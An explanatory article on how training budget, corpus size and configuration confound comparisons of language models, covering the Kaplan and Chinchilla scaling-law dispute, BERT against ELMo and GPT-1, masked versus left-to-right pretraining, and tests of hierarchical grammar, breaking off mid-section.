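# Pretraining budget, corpus size and configuration as confounds in studies of what language models learn

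## What can differ between two pretraining runs

A language model is a program that takes the start of a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Nearly all current language models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in setting those numbers. A training program runs the network over a large collection of text, called a corpus, and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts that text well. Later stages turn the result into a chatbot or a coding assistant, but the model learns most of what it can do with language during pretraining.

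Researchers also use pretrained models as evidence. If a network trained only on text assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair, then text alone was enough to learn that piece of grammar. If a new design outperforms an old one, the new design looks better. Researchers have drawn such conclusions at least since 2018, when Google released BERT, and they have often contradicted one another. In many of these disputes, the models differed in more than the property being studied, because one group had trained its model longer, on more text, or with settings that happened to suit it.

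### The quantities

Training begins by splitting the corpus into tokens, the units a model reads and predicts, which are mostly words and parts of words. The network takes a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for each candidate next token. (BERT instead predicts hidden tokens in the middle of a text.) The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one in twenty gives a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. The training program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the average, and moves them all slightly. This is one step, and a run takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of steps. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move per step. It normally rises from near zero during an opening phase called the warm-up, then decays over the rest of the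 run.

Model size, N, is the number of parameters. D is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. Corpus size is the number of unique tokens, and an epoch is one full pass over the corpus. The standard run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, so D was 131 billion. The corpus held about 23 billion unique tokens, so the run lasted between five and six epochs.

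Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues derive the usual estimate. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again, another 4N. A run over D tokens therefore costs

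C ≈ 6ND.

The estimate leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to each other. This part is small when texts are short and the network is wide.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters. Trained on 2 billion tokens, it costs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Trained on 20 billion tokens, it costs 1.2 × 10²⁰. Both would go by the name of "a 1B model", and they are far apart in quality. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of several hundred models with the formula

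L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is not fully predictable, and the other two terms are penalties for a finite model and for finite training. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the data and fitted the formula again; the corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these, the 1-billion-parameter model comes out at a loss of 3.00 after 2 billion tokens and 2.53 after 20 billion. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, falls from 20 to under 13. It is as if the model were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens instead of 20.

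Researchers normally measure a model's loss on text kept out of training, and the average loss on that text is the validation loss. They may measure it at the end of a run or on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during the run.

The configuration is everything besides N, D and the corpus, including the learning rate, warm-up, batch size, tokenizer and the rule for drawing initial weights. The formula has no term for any of these, so, as *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) points out, it cannot give the loss of a badly configured run. Even two runs with the same configuration end up slightly different if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

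### Confounds

A confound is a factor that differs together with the one under study and could produce the same result. Suppose a new model beats an old one, and that it has both a new method and a new setup (more text, say, or longer training). Write Y(method, setup) for the score. The published gap is then

Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)] + [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new method in the old setup, and the second is the effect of the changed setup on the new method. The difference between the two published scores is the sum of these effects. Separating them requires training a third model with the new method and the old setup.

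*On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Aßenmacher and Heumann, 2020) collects figures that help separate the effect of corpus size from that of the training recipe. RoBERTa, a 2019 reworking of BERT, used a revised training recipe and a 160 GB corpus, compared with BERT's 13 GB. It scored 5.19 points above the large version of BERT on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. A version of RoBERTa trained on only 16 GB scored 3.79 points above BERT. The revised recipe therefore accounted for 3.79 points on a small corpus, and the other 1.40 came with the move to the large one.

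The gap can also be split by enlarging BERT's corpus first and changing the recipe afterwards. This requires a fourth model, trained with BERT's recipe on 160 GB of text, which the comparison did not include. If that model had scored 4.00 points above BERT, the corpus would account for 4.00 points of the gap and the recipe for 1.19. The two splits agree only if the recipe adds the same amount on either corpus. If it does not, the factors interact, and there is no single figure for the recipe's share of the gap. Aßenmacher and Heumann would therefore avoid flat statements that one architecture is superior to another, and would state the size, quality and domain of the corpus and the length of training each time. Nityasya and colleagues, writing about BERT, compare the usual way of comparing models to testing two drugs at different doses.

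### What to hold equal

The remedy is controlled re-pretraining, which means training the compared models again from scratch with everything equal except the factor under study. But not everything can be equal at once, and two controlled comparisons can rank the same models differently depending on what they hold equal. If the 1-billion-parameter model and a 316-million-parameter model each train on 2 billion tokens, the formula gives losses of 3.00 and 3.18, so the larger model does better, though it uses about three times as much compute. With equal compute, the smaller model can process 6.3 billion tokens, which lowers its loss to 2.89, below the larger model's 3.00.

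Two runs with the same number of steps process different amounts of text if their batch sizes differ, because the number of tokens processed, D, is the number of steps times the batch size in tokens. Runs with the same D can also differ in how many unique tokens they use, which matters where text is scarce. One run may train on new text throughout while the other repeats a small corpus many times.

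A compute-matched comparison gives each model the same total training compute. The best-known example compares two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 fields, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. The models also differed in other ways. Chinchilla was trained with a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), a slightly different tokenizer, a higher peak learning rate, smaller batches and a somewhat different mix of the same text sources. Its larger training set could also have contained more of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on its lead in plain text prediction than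 on its results on benchmarks such as MMLU.

In an additive comparison, one model gets the same training as the other plus an extra stage. For example, a group might train one model on English alone, and another on computer code first and then on the same English. If the second model does better, the extra stage helped, but this design can't rule out that an equal amount of extra English would have helped at least as much. Adding a third model that gets the extra English makes the comparison compute-matched. An additive design is still reasonable when no more English is available, because the realistic alternative to the extra stage is then no extra stage.

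### A worked example: how large should a model be?

The most consequential known confounds affect the scaling laws themselves. For a given compute budget C, one model size, N*, gives the lowest loss. A larger model would get too few tokens, and a smaller one would lack capacity. Researchers model N* as a power law, N* ∝ C^a. Because C is 6ND, the best number of tokens, D*, grows as C^(1−a).

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found a = 0.88. They knew that their fixed batch of 524,288 tokens was inefficient for some of the runs. After estimating what each result would have cost with small batches, they reported a = 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated a in three ways: 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. (The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues moves the lowest of these to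 0.51.)

The two recommendations differ much more at large budgets than at small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the 2020 recommendation as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27. For a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, this gives 1.6 billion parameters and 12 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would pick 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, the 2020 formulas give about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues give 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers mostly followed the earlier advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The later rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only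 for the loss at a fixed training budget. Many developers now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the two groups disagreed partly because of how the earlier study set the learning rate. That study used one schedule for all runs, with a decay stretched over 130 billion tokens, and took the losses for shorter training from intermediate checkpoints. The learning rate is still high at such a checkpoint, so the loss is worse than in a run whose decay ends there, which makes short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had under 100 million parameters, while most of their own had over 500 million. They showed that a mismatched decay raises the loss, but not that it changes a.

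Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced the 2020 result with 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two corpora, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. OpenWebText2 resembles the corpus that Kaplan and colleagues used, and RefinedWeb resembles about half of the one that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Then they changed one setting at a time, over more than 900 training runs in all. Each row of the table includes the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a learning rate without decay.

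| Setting changed | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Cost of the last layer included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run's length | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

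The largest single drop comes from how parameters and compute are counted. The last layer of a model turns an internal vector into a score for each vocabulary entry, of which there are about 50,000 here. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of N, together with the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors at the input), because their curves looked cleaner that way. They also left the layer's compute out of C. This shrinks N from 5.2 million to 0.3 million in the smallest model of Porian and colleagues, but by only 8% in their largest. Undercounting N by some factor also undercounts C by the same factor. On a logarithmic plot of N* against C, the points for small models therefore shift down and to the left by equal amounts, which makes a line with a true slope near one half steeper.

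The warm-up distorted the training itself. Kaplan and colleagues let the learning rate climb for 3,000 steps in every run, which at their batch size is 1.57 billion tokens. A model with 5 million parameters, at 20 tokens for each, needs about 100 million tokens, so it would finish training with the learning rate at a fifteenth of its peak. Small models therefore did best when they trained for longer than they otherwise should have, because they had to get through the warm-up. Larger budgets didn't require this extra training, so the best number of tokens grew slowly at first, and nearly all the added compute appeared to belong in N. Porian and colleagues set the warm-up to as many tokens as the model has parameters, and the exponent a fell to 0.60. Their rule is a heuristic, and according to *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), the best warm-up depends on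 both the length of the run and the peak learning rate.

Learning rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the cause, changed the scaling exponent a by only about 0.03. Decay lowers the loss, more so at larger budgets, but it does so by similar amounts for competing model sizes and so barely changes which size is best.

The remaining difference was tuning. With a batch of 524,288 tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes for models of up to 108 million parameters, checked the results at 220 million, and extrapolated to the rest. The smallest model used a batch of about 41,000 tokens and a learning rate four times the original. Small batches also required a change to β₂, which controls how long the optimizer averages over past gradients. With these changes, a was 0.497 on RefinedWeb,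 and the fitted law puts the best model size for Chinchilla's budget within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. The tuning could have biased this result, because it was done at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues found best, and the best ratio then found on RefinedWeb was similar, at 14 to 16. Porian and colleagues checked their tuning data for this bias and judged it unlikely to matter much, and the same settings carried over to OpenWebText2 without new tuning.

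Another experiment helps check whether the order of the changes matters. Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but restored the old parameter count and warm-up, and got a = 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported after their batch-size adjustment. On RefinedWeb, then, tuning lowers a by 0.118 if it comes first (from 0.835 to 0.717) and by 0.105 if it comes last (from 0.602 to 0.497). These reductions are similar, so the factors hardly interact.

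Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same answer mostly with algebra. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its embedding parameters grow with the width and its other parameters grow with the cube of the width, so embeddings make up a large share of the parameters only in small models. Pearce and Song rewrote the fitted loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues in terms of non-embedding parameters and simulated training curves for models in the size range of the 2020 study. A power law fitted to those curves has an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants are used in the formula. They then trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and found an exponent of a = 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when leaving out embeddings.

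Here the two factors, how parameters are counted and how large the models are, interact about as strongly as they can. Small models give the high figure only when embedding parameters are left out of the count. When those are included, small models give roughly 0.5, and large models give roughly 0.5 with either count. Someone decomposing the effect from the 2020 setup would therefore attribute all of it to whichever factor they changed first.

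The two reconciliations agree that the parameter count is the biggest cause, that decay is a minor one and that the learning rate needs tuning for each model size. They disagree about the warm-up, which Pearce and Song do not identify as a cause. Much of this disagreement arises because they explain different numbers. Pearce and Song start from the adjusted 0.73, and counting alone accounts for the whole drop to 0.5. Porian and colleagues start from the raw 0.88, and in their runs counting accounts for somewhat under half of the drop. Even from 0.73, though, the warm-up still explains part of the gap in their results. Their evidence on this point is stronger because they trained at roughly the compute scale of the original study, about a thousand times that of Pearce and Song's experiments.

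Later work has not fully settled how much the method of counting parameters and FLOPs matters. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted scaling laws to several sets of runs. On the data of Porian and colleagues, dropping embeddings from N changed the law substantially, while dropping them from C barely changed it. They also surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that 15 do not explain how they count parameters or FLOPs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of counting on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and all six gave reasonable laws. This is in some tension with Pearce and Song, but Lourie and colleagues mainly judge a law by how well it forecasts the loss of larger models, and two laws can both forecast well while implying different values of a.

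Lourie and colleagues found that tuning decided whether they could see a scaling law. They saw none when they tried 4 or 16 configurations per model size. One appeared with 64 configurations, and it was accurate with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to configuration. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly drawn configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Controlled re-pretraining is practical mainly at small sizes, where a shared default configuration is most likely to favour one of the compared models by accident.

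## BERT against ELMo and GPT-1: how much the masked objective explains

Three pretrained language models came out in 2018: ELMo in February, OpenAI's GPT-1 in June and Google's BERT in October. On GLUE, ELMo averaged 70.3, GPT-1 74.4 and the smaller version of BERT 79.1. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, credited the lead mainly to a new training objective, in which the network predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them. But the three models also differed in corpus, network and length of training. When Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, trained models on all three objectives in one configuration, most of ELMo's deficit disappeared.

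### The three objectives

GPT-1 is a left-to-right model: it predicts each token from the tokens before it. For a text x₁, …, x_T, training maximises

Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

GPT-1 is a transformer, a network built around attention. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because otherwise the input would include the word the network is trained to predict. In "the bank of the river", the representation of "bank" therefore cannot reflect "river".

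ELMo adds a second model that reads backwards. Its objective, as *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) sets it out, is the sum of the two directions:

Σₜ [log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + log p(xₜ | xₜ₊₁, …, x_T)].

Both of ELMo's networks are LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a running state. ELMo represents a word by joining the two networks' states. At "bank", one state reflects "the" and the other reflects "of the river", but neither network uses both sides in its calculations.

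Devlin and colleagues wanted every layer of the network to use both sides. Ordinary word prediction does not allow this, because in a network with several layers the neighbours of a word pass information about it back to its own position, and the network could simply copy the answer. BERT's training program therefore picks 15% of the tokens at random and asks the network to recover only those. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% as they are, because the mask symbol never occurs in the tasks the model will face later. With M as the set of picked tokens and x_M as the altered text, the objective is

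Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x_M).

The drawback of the masked objective is that BERT has a prediction to learn from at only about every seventh token, while a left-to-right model has one at practically every token.

### What else differed

Each GLUE task comes with between 2,500 and almost 400,000 labelled examples. In the published ELMo results, the pretrained network stayed frozen and supplied features to a separate model for the task. OpenAI and Google instead continued to train all the network's parameters on the labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The table lists this and the other main differences. ELMo's size is from *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (2023), and its corpus size is from *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021).

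| | ELMo | GPT-1 | BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two-direction LSTM | Transformer | Transformer |
| Parameters | 94 million | 117 million | 110 million |
| Corpus | About 1 billion words, in shuffled sentences | Smaller than BERT's; includes BookCorpus | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| Length of training | 10 epochs | 100 epochs, batches of 64 sequences | 1 million steps, batches of 256 sequences |
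| Extra objective | None | None | Judging whether one passage follows another |
| Use on a task | Frozen features | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |

Devlin and colleagues controlled for some of these confounds. They made BERT Base about the same size as GPT-1, and they trained a left-to-right version on BERT's corpus with BERT's settings. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the masked version scored 83.9 and the left-to-right version 82.1. On SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive, the scores were 92.6 and 92.1. The gap was far larger on SQuAD, where the model marks the answer to a question in a passage, with scores of 87.9 and 77.8. Masking therefore helped when the corpus and settings were matched, although the settings had been chosen for the masked model.

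Devlin et al. trained no matched version of ELMo. They argued that two networks take twice as much compute as one, that a right-to-left model processes the passage without access to the question, and that a network that uses context from both sides in every layer is strictly more powerful. These are reasonable grounds for preferring BERT's design, but they do not show how much of the 8.8-point gap to ELMo came from masking.

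### An undertrained BERT

BERT could be improved a lot without changing its masked objective. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that it was "significantly undertrained". They kept the objective and the architecture of BERT Large, the 340-million-parameter version, and changed the rest of the training. On nearly the same corpus, MNLI accuracy rose from 86.6% to 89.0%. Using ten times as much text raised it to 89.3%, and training for five times as many steps on that text raised it to 90.2%.

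Longer training also accounts for part of the jump to 89.0%. BERT trained for a million steps of 256 sequences, while RoBERTa trained for 100,000 steps of about 8,000, or 3.2 times as many sequences. RoBERTa's lead over BERT on the small corpus therefore includes the benefit of more passes over the text. When Liu and colleagues held compute and epochs equal and varied only batch size and learning rate, MNLI accuracy ranged from 84.6% to 85.2%.

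Liu and colleagues also found that performance did not suffer when they dropped next-sentence prediction, BERT's additional objective of judging whether one passage follows another. Devlin and colleagues had found this objective useful, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the earlier test removed the objective while still giving the model pairs of passages.

RoBERTa also weakened the case for the objective of XLNet, a 2019 model that predicts words in varying orders and was trained on almost ten times BERT's data. RoBERTa kept BERT's objective and beat XLNet on most tasks after 300,000 steps. XLNet's objective may still have helped, since a version trained on BERT's corpus, with BERT's batch size and number of steps, scored 1.8 points above BERT Large on MNLI. Liu and colleagues note that XLNet might also have improved with more tuning.

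### All three in one configuration

Nityasya and colleagues trained BERT Base's 110-million-parameter transformer on each objective, using BERT's tokenizer and its 3.3 billion words of training text. Each model trained for 1 million steps of 256 sequences, up to 512 tokens long, or about 131 billion tokens. They left out BERT's next-sentence prediction objective and spent similar compute tuning each model's learning rates. They fine-tuned each model 42 times for each GLUE task, with different learning rates, batch sizes and random seeds, and submitted the version that did best on validation data to the GLUE test server.

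| Model | Published | Retrained, 1 million steps | Retrained, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-1 (left-to-right) | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Right-to-left model | | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| ELMo, modified | 70.3 | 76.8 | |
| Left-to-right and right-to-left combined | | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Two left-to-right models combined | | 75.6 | |

(Devlin and colleagues reported slightly higher published averages, 79.6, 75.1 and 71.0, because they counted MNLI's two test sets separately.)

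The gap between BERT and ELMo can now be split, by changing the setup first and the objective second:

79.1 − 70.3 = (76.8 − 70.3) + (78.0 − 76.8) + (79.1 − 78.0)

8.8 = 6.5 + 1.2 + 1.1.

ELMo gains 6.5 points from BERT's setup, and masking adds 1.2 in that setup. The remaining 1.1 points of the published gap are the difference between the published BERT and its rerun, and more than half of that difference comes from RTE, a task with 2,500 training examples. Even if masking accounted for all of that difference, it would explain about a quarter of the published gap. How much masking would have added in ELMo's original setup is unknown, because none of the models compared was a frozen masked LSTM trained on a billion words.

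The 6.5-point difference reflects a larger corpus, a transformer in place of LSTMs, and fine-tuning in place of frozen features, all of which Nityasya and colleagues changed together. It would be rash to attribute most of the difference to the transformer, because LSTMs did better than the other architectures on all four tasks in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018), a controlled comparison of bidirectional models used as frozen features. The transformer's advantage may depend on fine-tuning or on more text, in which case the factors interact and the difference can't be divided among them.

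The ranking of the objectives depends on the training budget. After 200,000 steps, BERT leads the left-to-right model by only 0.5 points and trails a combination of two one-direction models by 1.1. By a million steps, BERT has gained another 3.2 points and the combination only 0.4, which puts BERT ahead. In Nityasya and colleagues' drug analogy, drug A may do better only because patients take it ten times a day and drug B twice, and B may be the better drug at low doses.

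The BERT paper attributes the masked model's slow start to its making fewer predictions per step. In 200,000 steps the left-to-right model makes about 26 billion predictions. BERT, which predicts only 15% of tokens, makes about 4 billion in the same number of steps and fewer than 20 billion in the full million. This difference explains the slow start but not BERT's later lead, which presumably comes from using context from both sides.

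### How solid the numbers are

The retrained left-to-right model's MNLI score of 87.4 looks wrong, since it is above even BERT Large's 86.7. The right-to-left model scores 82.0, the published GPT-1 scores 82.1, and two left-to-right models combined score 83.5. Combining a model with a second one like it should not lower the score by four points. Replacing 87.4 with 82.0 lowers the retrained GPT-1's average from 75.4 to 74.7 and widens BERT's lead over it from 2.6 to 3.3 points. Retraining would then have improved GPT-1 by only 0.3 points, so the case that BERT's published lead came mostly from setup is much weaker for GPT-1 than for ELMo.

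The ELMo comparison has a different problem, because the rerun is not quite ELMo. The original joins the outputs of its two networks and classifies the result. Nityasya and colleagues let each network compute its own probability for each label, averaged the two probabilities, and fine-tuned both networks together on the average. In preliminary tests this did about 0.5 points better than the original method, so a more faithful ELMo might trail BERT by about 1.7 points. The rerun also uses two networks of 110 million parameters each, so the pair is twice BERT's size and, if each network got the full million steps, used twice its compute, as Devlin and colleagues had warned. The same applies to the combined models that beat BERT at 200,000 steps. Some of the gain comes from having two networks, but probably not all of it, because two left-to-right models together do worse than one left-to-right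 and one right-to-left model.

GLUE is also a favourable test for one-direction models. Its tasks are judgments about whole sentences or pairs of sentences, but Devlin and colleagues found the largest gap in marking answers in a passage, which Nityasya and colleagues did not test. The finding that masking explains at most about a quarter of the gap is therefore limited to GLUE.

### Scientific debt

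Nityasya and colleagues use "scientific debt" for what builds up when each new model changes the objective, the corpus, the size and the settings at once. The term is modelled on technical debt, the rework that programmers face after releasing software in a hurry. They accept that releasing models quickly has benefits, since other groups can use a better model before anyone knows why it is better. The risk is that researchers then put their effort into the wrong component. Much of the credit for BERT went to masking, but the larger corpus, together with the transformer and fine-tuning that GPT-1 already had, explains more of its improvement over ELMo than masking does. Their remedies include public standard corpora in several sizes and as much tuning for the baselines as for the new model. These comparisons take a lot of compute. Their own pretraining runs took 8,700 GPU-hours, and the whole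 study used as much compute as training ten BERTs.

A more recent case of this kind is ModernBERT, a fast masked model from late 2024. Its developers reported better results than DeBERTaV3, the previous leader, but did not disclose their training data. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained a French ModernBERT on the 275-billion-token corpus of an existing French DeBERTaV3. DeBERTaV3 scored higher on all five tasks, for example 84.8 to 83.3 on the French version of MNLI, though its lead on paraphrase detection was within the spread between fine-tuning runs.

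ModernBERT processed 1 trillion tokens in training and DeBERTaV3 only 275 billion, which strengthens the result. One likely reason for DeBERTaV3's efficiency is its objective, in which a small helper network fills in the masked words and the main network judges whether each token is original or replaced, so every token provides a training signal. However, ModernBERT used less GPU time, 1,300 hours against about 2,700, partly because its code is better optimised.

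Nityasya and colleagues acknowledge their experiment's limits. It covers three old models, in English, on a corpus that was small even by 2023 standards, and they think it "rather likely" that the gaps between the models would change under other shared settings. They also ask what would happen with longer training.

### Masked against left-to-right training in 2025

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, most of them on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. An encoder is a model that attends to the text on both sides of each token. All models processed the same text in the same order. The table gives average scores for 610-million-parameter models at four points in training, with the masked model first and the left-to-right model second.

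| Tokens | Sentence classification | Question answering | Document retrieval | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 72.5 / 78.6 | 27.9 / 34.3 | 54.5 / 65.2 | 89.4 / 91.2 |
| 24 billion | 81.4 / 80.6 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 66.3 / 71.0 | 91.3 / 92.1 |
| 47 billion | 85.6 / 82.7 | 48.4 / 40.8 | 76.2 / 75.6 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| 94 billion | 86.4 / 83.5 | 57.9 / 42.0 | 79.3 / 76.1 | 92.0 / 92.7 |

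Left-to-right training leads early on all four tasks, but masked training overtakes it on three. On classification, this happens between 12 and 24 billion tokens. Nityasya and colleagues found a near tie at 26 billion tokens with a smaller network and a lower masking rate, so the two studies agree fairly well. In the 2023 runs, the models went over a small corpus dozens of times, so left-to-right training might have stalled because the models had nothing new to learn from. The new study rules out that explanation, because left-to-right training levelled off even though the text did not repeat.

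The final 16-point gap in question answering supports the concern that GLUE understates what masking contributes. But the gap may exaggerate that contribution, because Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues switched all models to two-sided attention for fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues had avoided this step because it lowered their left-to-right model's scores.

With a fixed budget, combining the objectives worked best in this study. A model trained left-to-right for a quarter of the steps and with masking for the rest scored 87.9 on classification and 67.8 on question answering, against 87.0 and 62.8 for masking throughout. Part of this advantage comes from the baseline's masking rate. All of these runs hid 40% of the tokens in masked training, and a purely masked model that hid 20% scored 87.6 and 65.0, though it did worse on retrieval.

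Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, dispute that left-to-right training is a good start. Their Ettin suite pairs masked and left-to-right models of 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained with the same recipe on the same data, for up to 2 trillion tokens. At this scale the masked models are clearly better at classification. One with 150 million parameters scores 89.2 on MNLI, while a left-to-right model with 400 million scores 88.2. The left-to-right models are better on average at generative tasks. The researchers then trained the finished left-to-right models on another 50 billion tokens with the masked objective. This hardly helped on MNLI, and it narrowed the gap on retrieval without closing it, even though the converted models had had more training in total. Weller and colleagues suspect that the two-stage plan succeeded only because its budget was 100 billion tokens,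 at which the denser signal of left-to-right training still matters a lot.

That may be right, but the studies also differ in how much of the training was masked. In the Ettin conversions, it was about 2.5%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added a similarly brief masked stage, about 4.5% of the total, to a finished left-to-right model. This two-stage model also fell short of a masked model given the same extra steps, scoring 85.4 against 87.1 on classification and 47.9 against 63.6 on question answering. With a third of the training masked, the two-stage model was ahead on classification and only a point behind on question answering. The two groups therefore have similar results where their designs are similar. To separate the effect of the budget's size from that of the share of masking, someone would have to train a model on 2 trillion tokens with most of them in the masked stage, which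 neither group did.

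## Do transformers learn hierarchical grammar? The effect of stopping training early

Training length has also changed the answer to an older question, whether a network can learn from examples alone that grammar depends on sentence structure and not just word order. In 2021 and 2022, two groups reported that transformers trained from scratch fail a standard test of this. In 2023, a third group trained transformers well past the usual stopping point, and most of those with the right depth passed. The models in these studies are small and learn a single grammatical task from artificial sentences, so later groups could repeat the experiment with 50 or 80 random seeds.

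### One statement, two rules

The usual version of the test comes from *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). A network reads a statement and has to turn it into a yes-or-no question. For example, "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" contains two auxiliary verbs, "doesn't" and "does", and the network has to move one of them to the front.

The hierarchical rule depends on the sentence's structure. The subject is "my walrus who doesn't sing" and the main verb phrase is "does move". Because "doesn't" is in a relative clause within the subject, it stays in place and "does" moves. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, regardless of structure.

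| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

All the questions in the training data are like those in the first two rows, where the main auxiliary is also the first one, so either rule gives the right answer. Questions make up half of the 100,000 training examples. In the other half, the network only has to copy a statement. Some of these statements have a relative clause on the subject, like the one in the third row, but the training data never includes an example of turning such a statement into a question.

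Only the generalization set, 10,000 statements of the third kind, distinguishes the two rules. Researchers usually score just the first word of the answer, because small networks make unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing sentences that would show which rule is correct. McCoy and colleagues looked for such a bias in recurrent networks, the family that includes ELMo's LSTMs. Some of the networks followed the hierarchical rule when forming questions, but only one built around the correct parse tree of each sentence also followed it on a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense.

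### The negative results

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) gave the test to sequence-to-sequence transformers with no more than three layers. In these models, one network (the encoder) reads the statement and another (the decoder) writes the answer. Petty and Frank used early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving, and found that the transformers tended to follow the linear rule.

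In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) trained one-layer sequence-to-sequence transformers on a slightly different set of sentences. The models got 95% of the in-domain test questions entirely right, but on the generalization set they picked the correct first word 7% of the time. Nearly all the other answers followed the linear rule. Scores were between 4% and 7% on three similar tests, one on German questions and two on turning active sentences into passive ones in English and German.

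Mueller and colleagues took their training settings from McCoy and colleagues, whose program checked the validation score every 1,000 batches. It trained for at least 30,000 batches, then stopped once three checks in a row showed no improvement.

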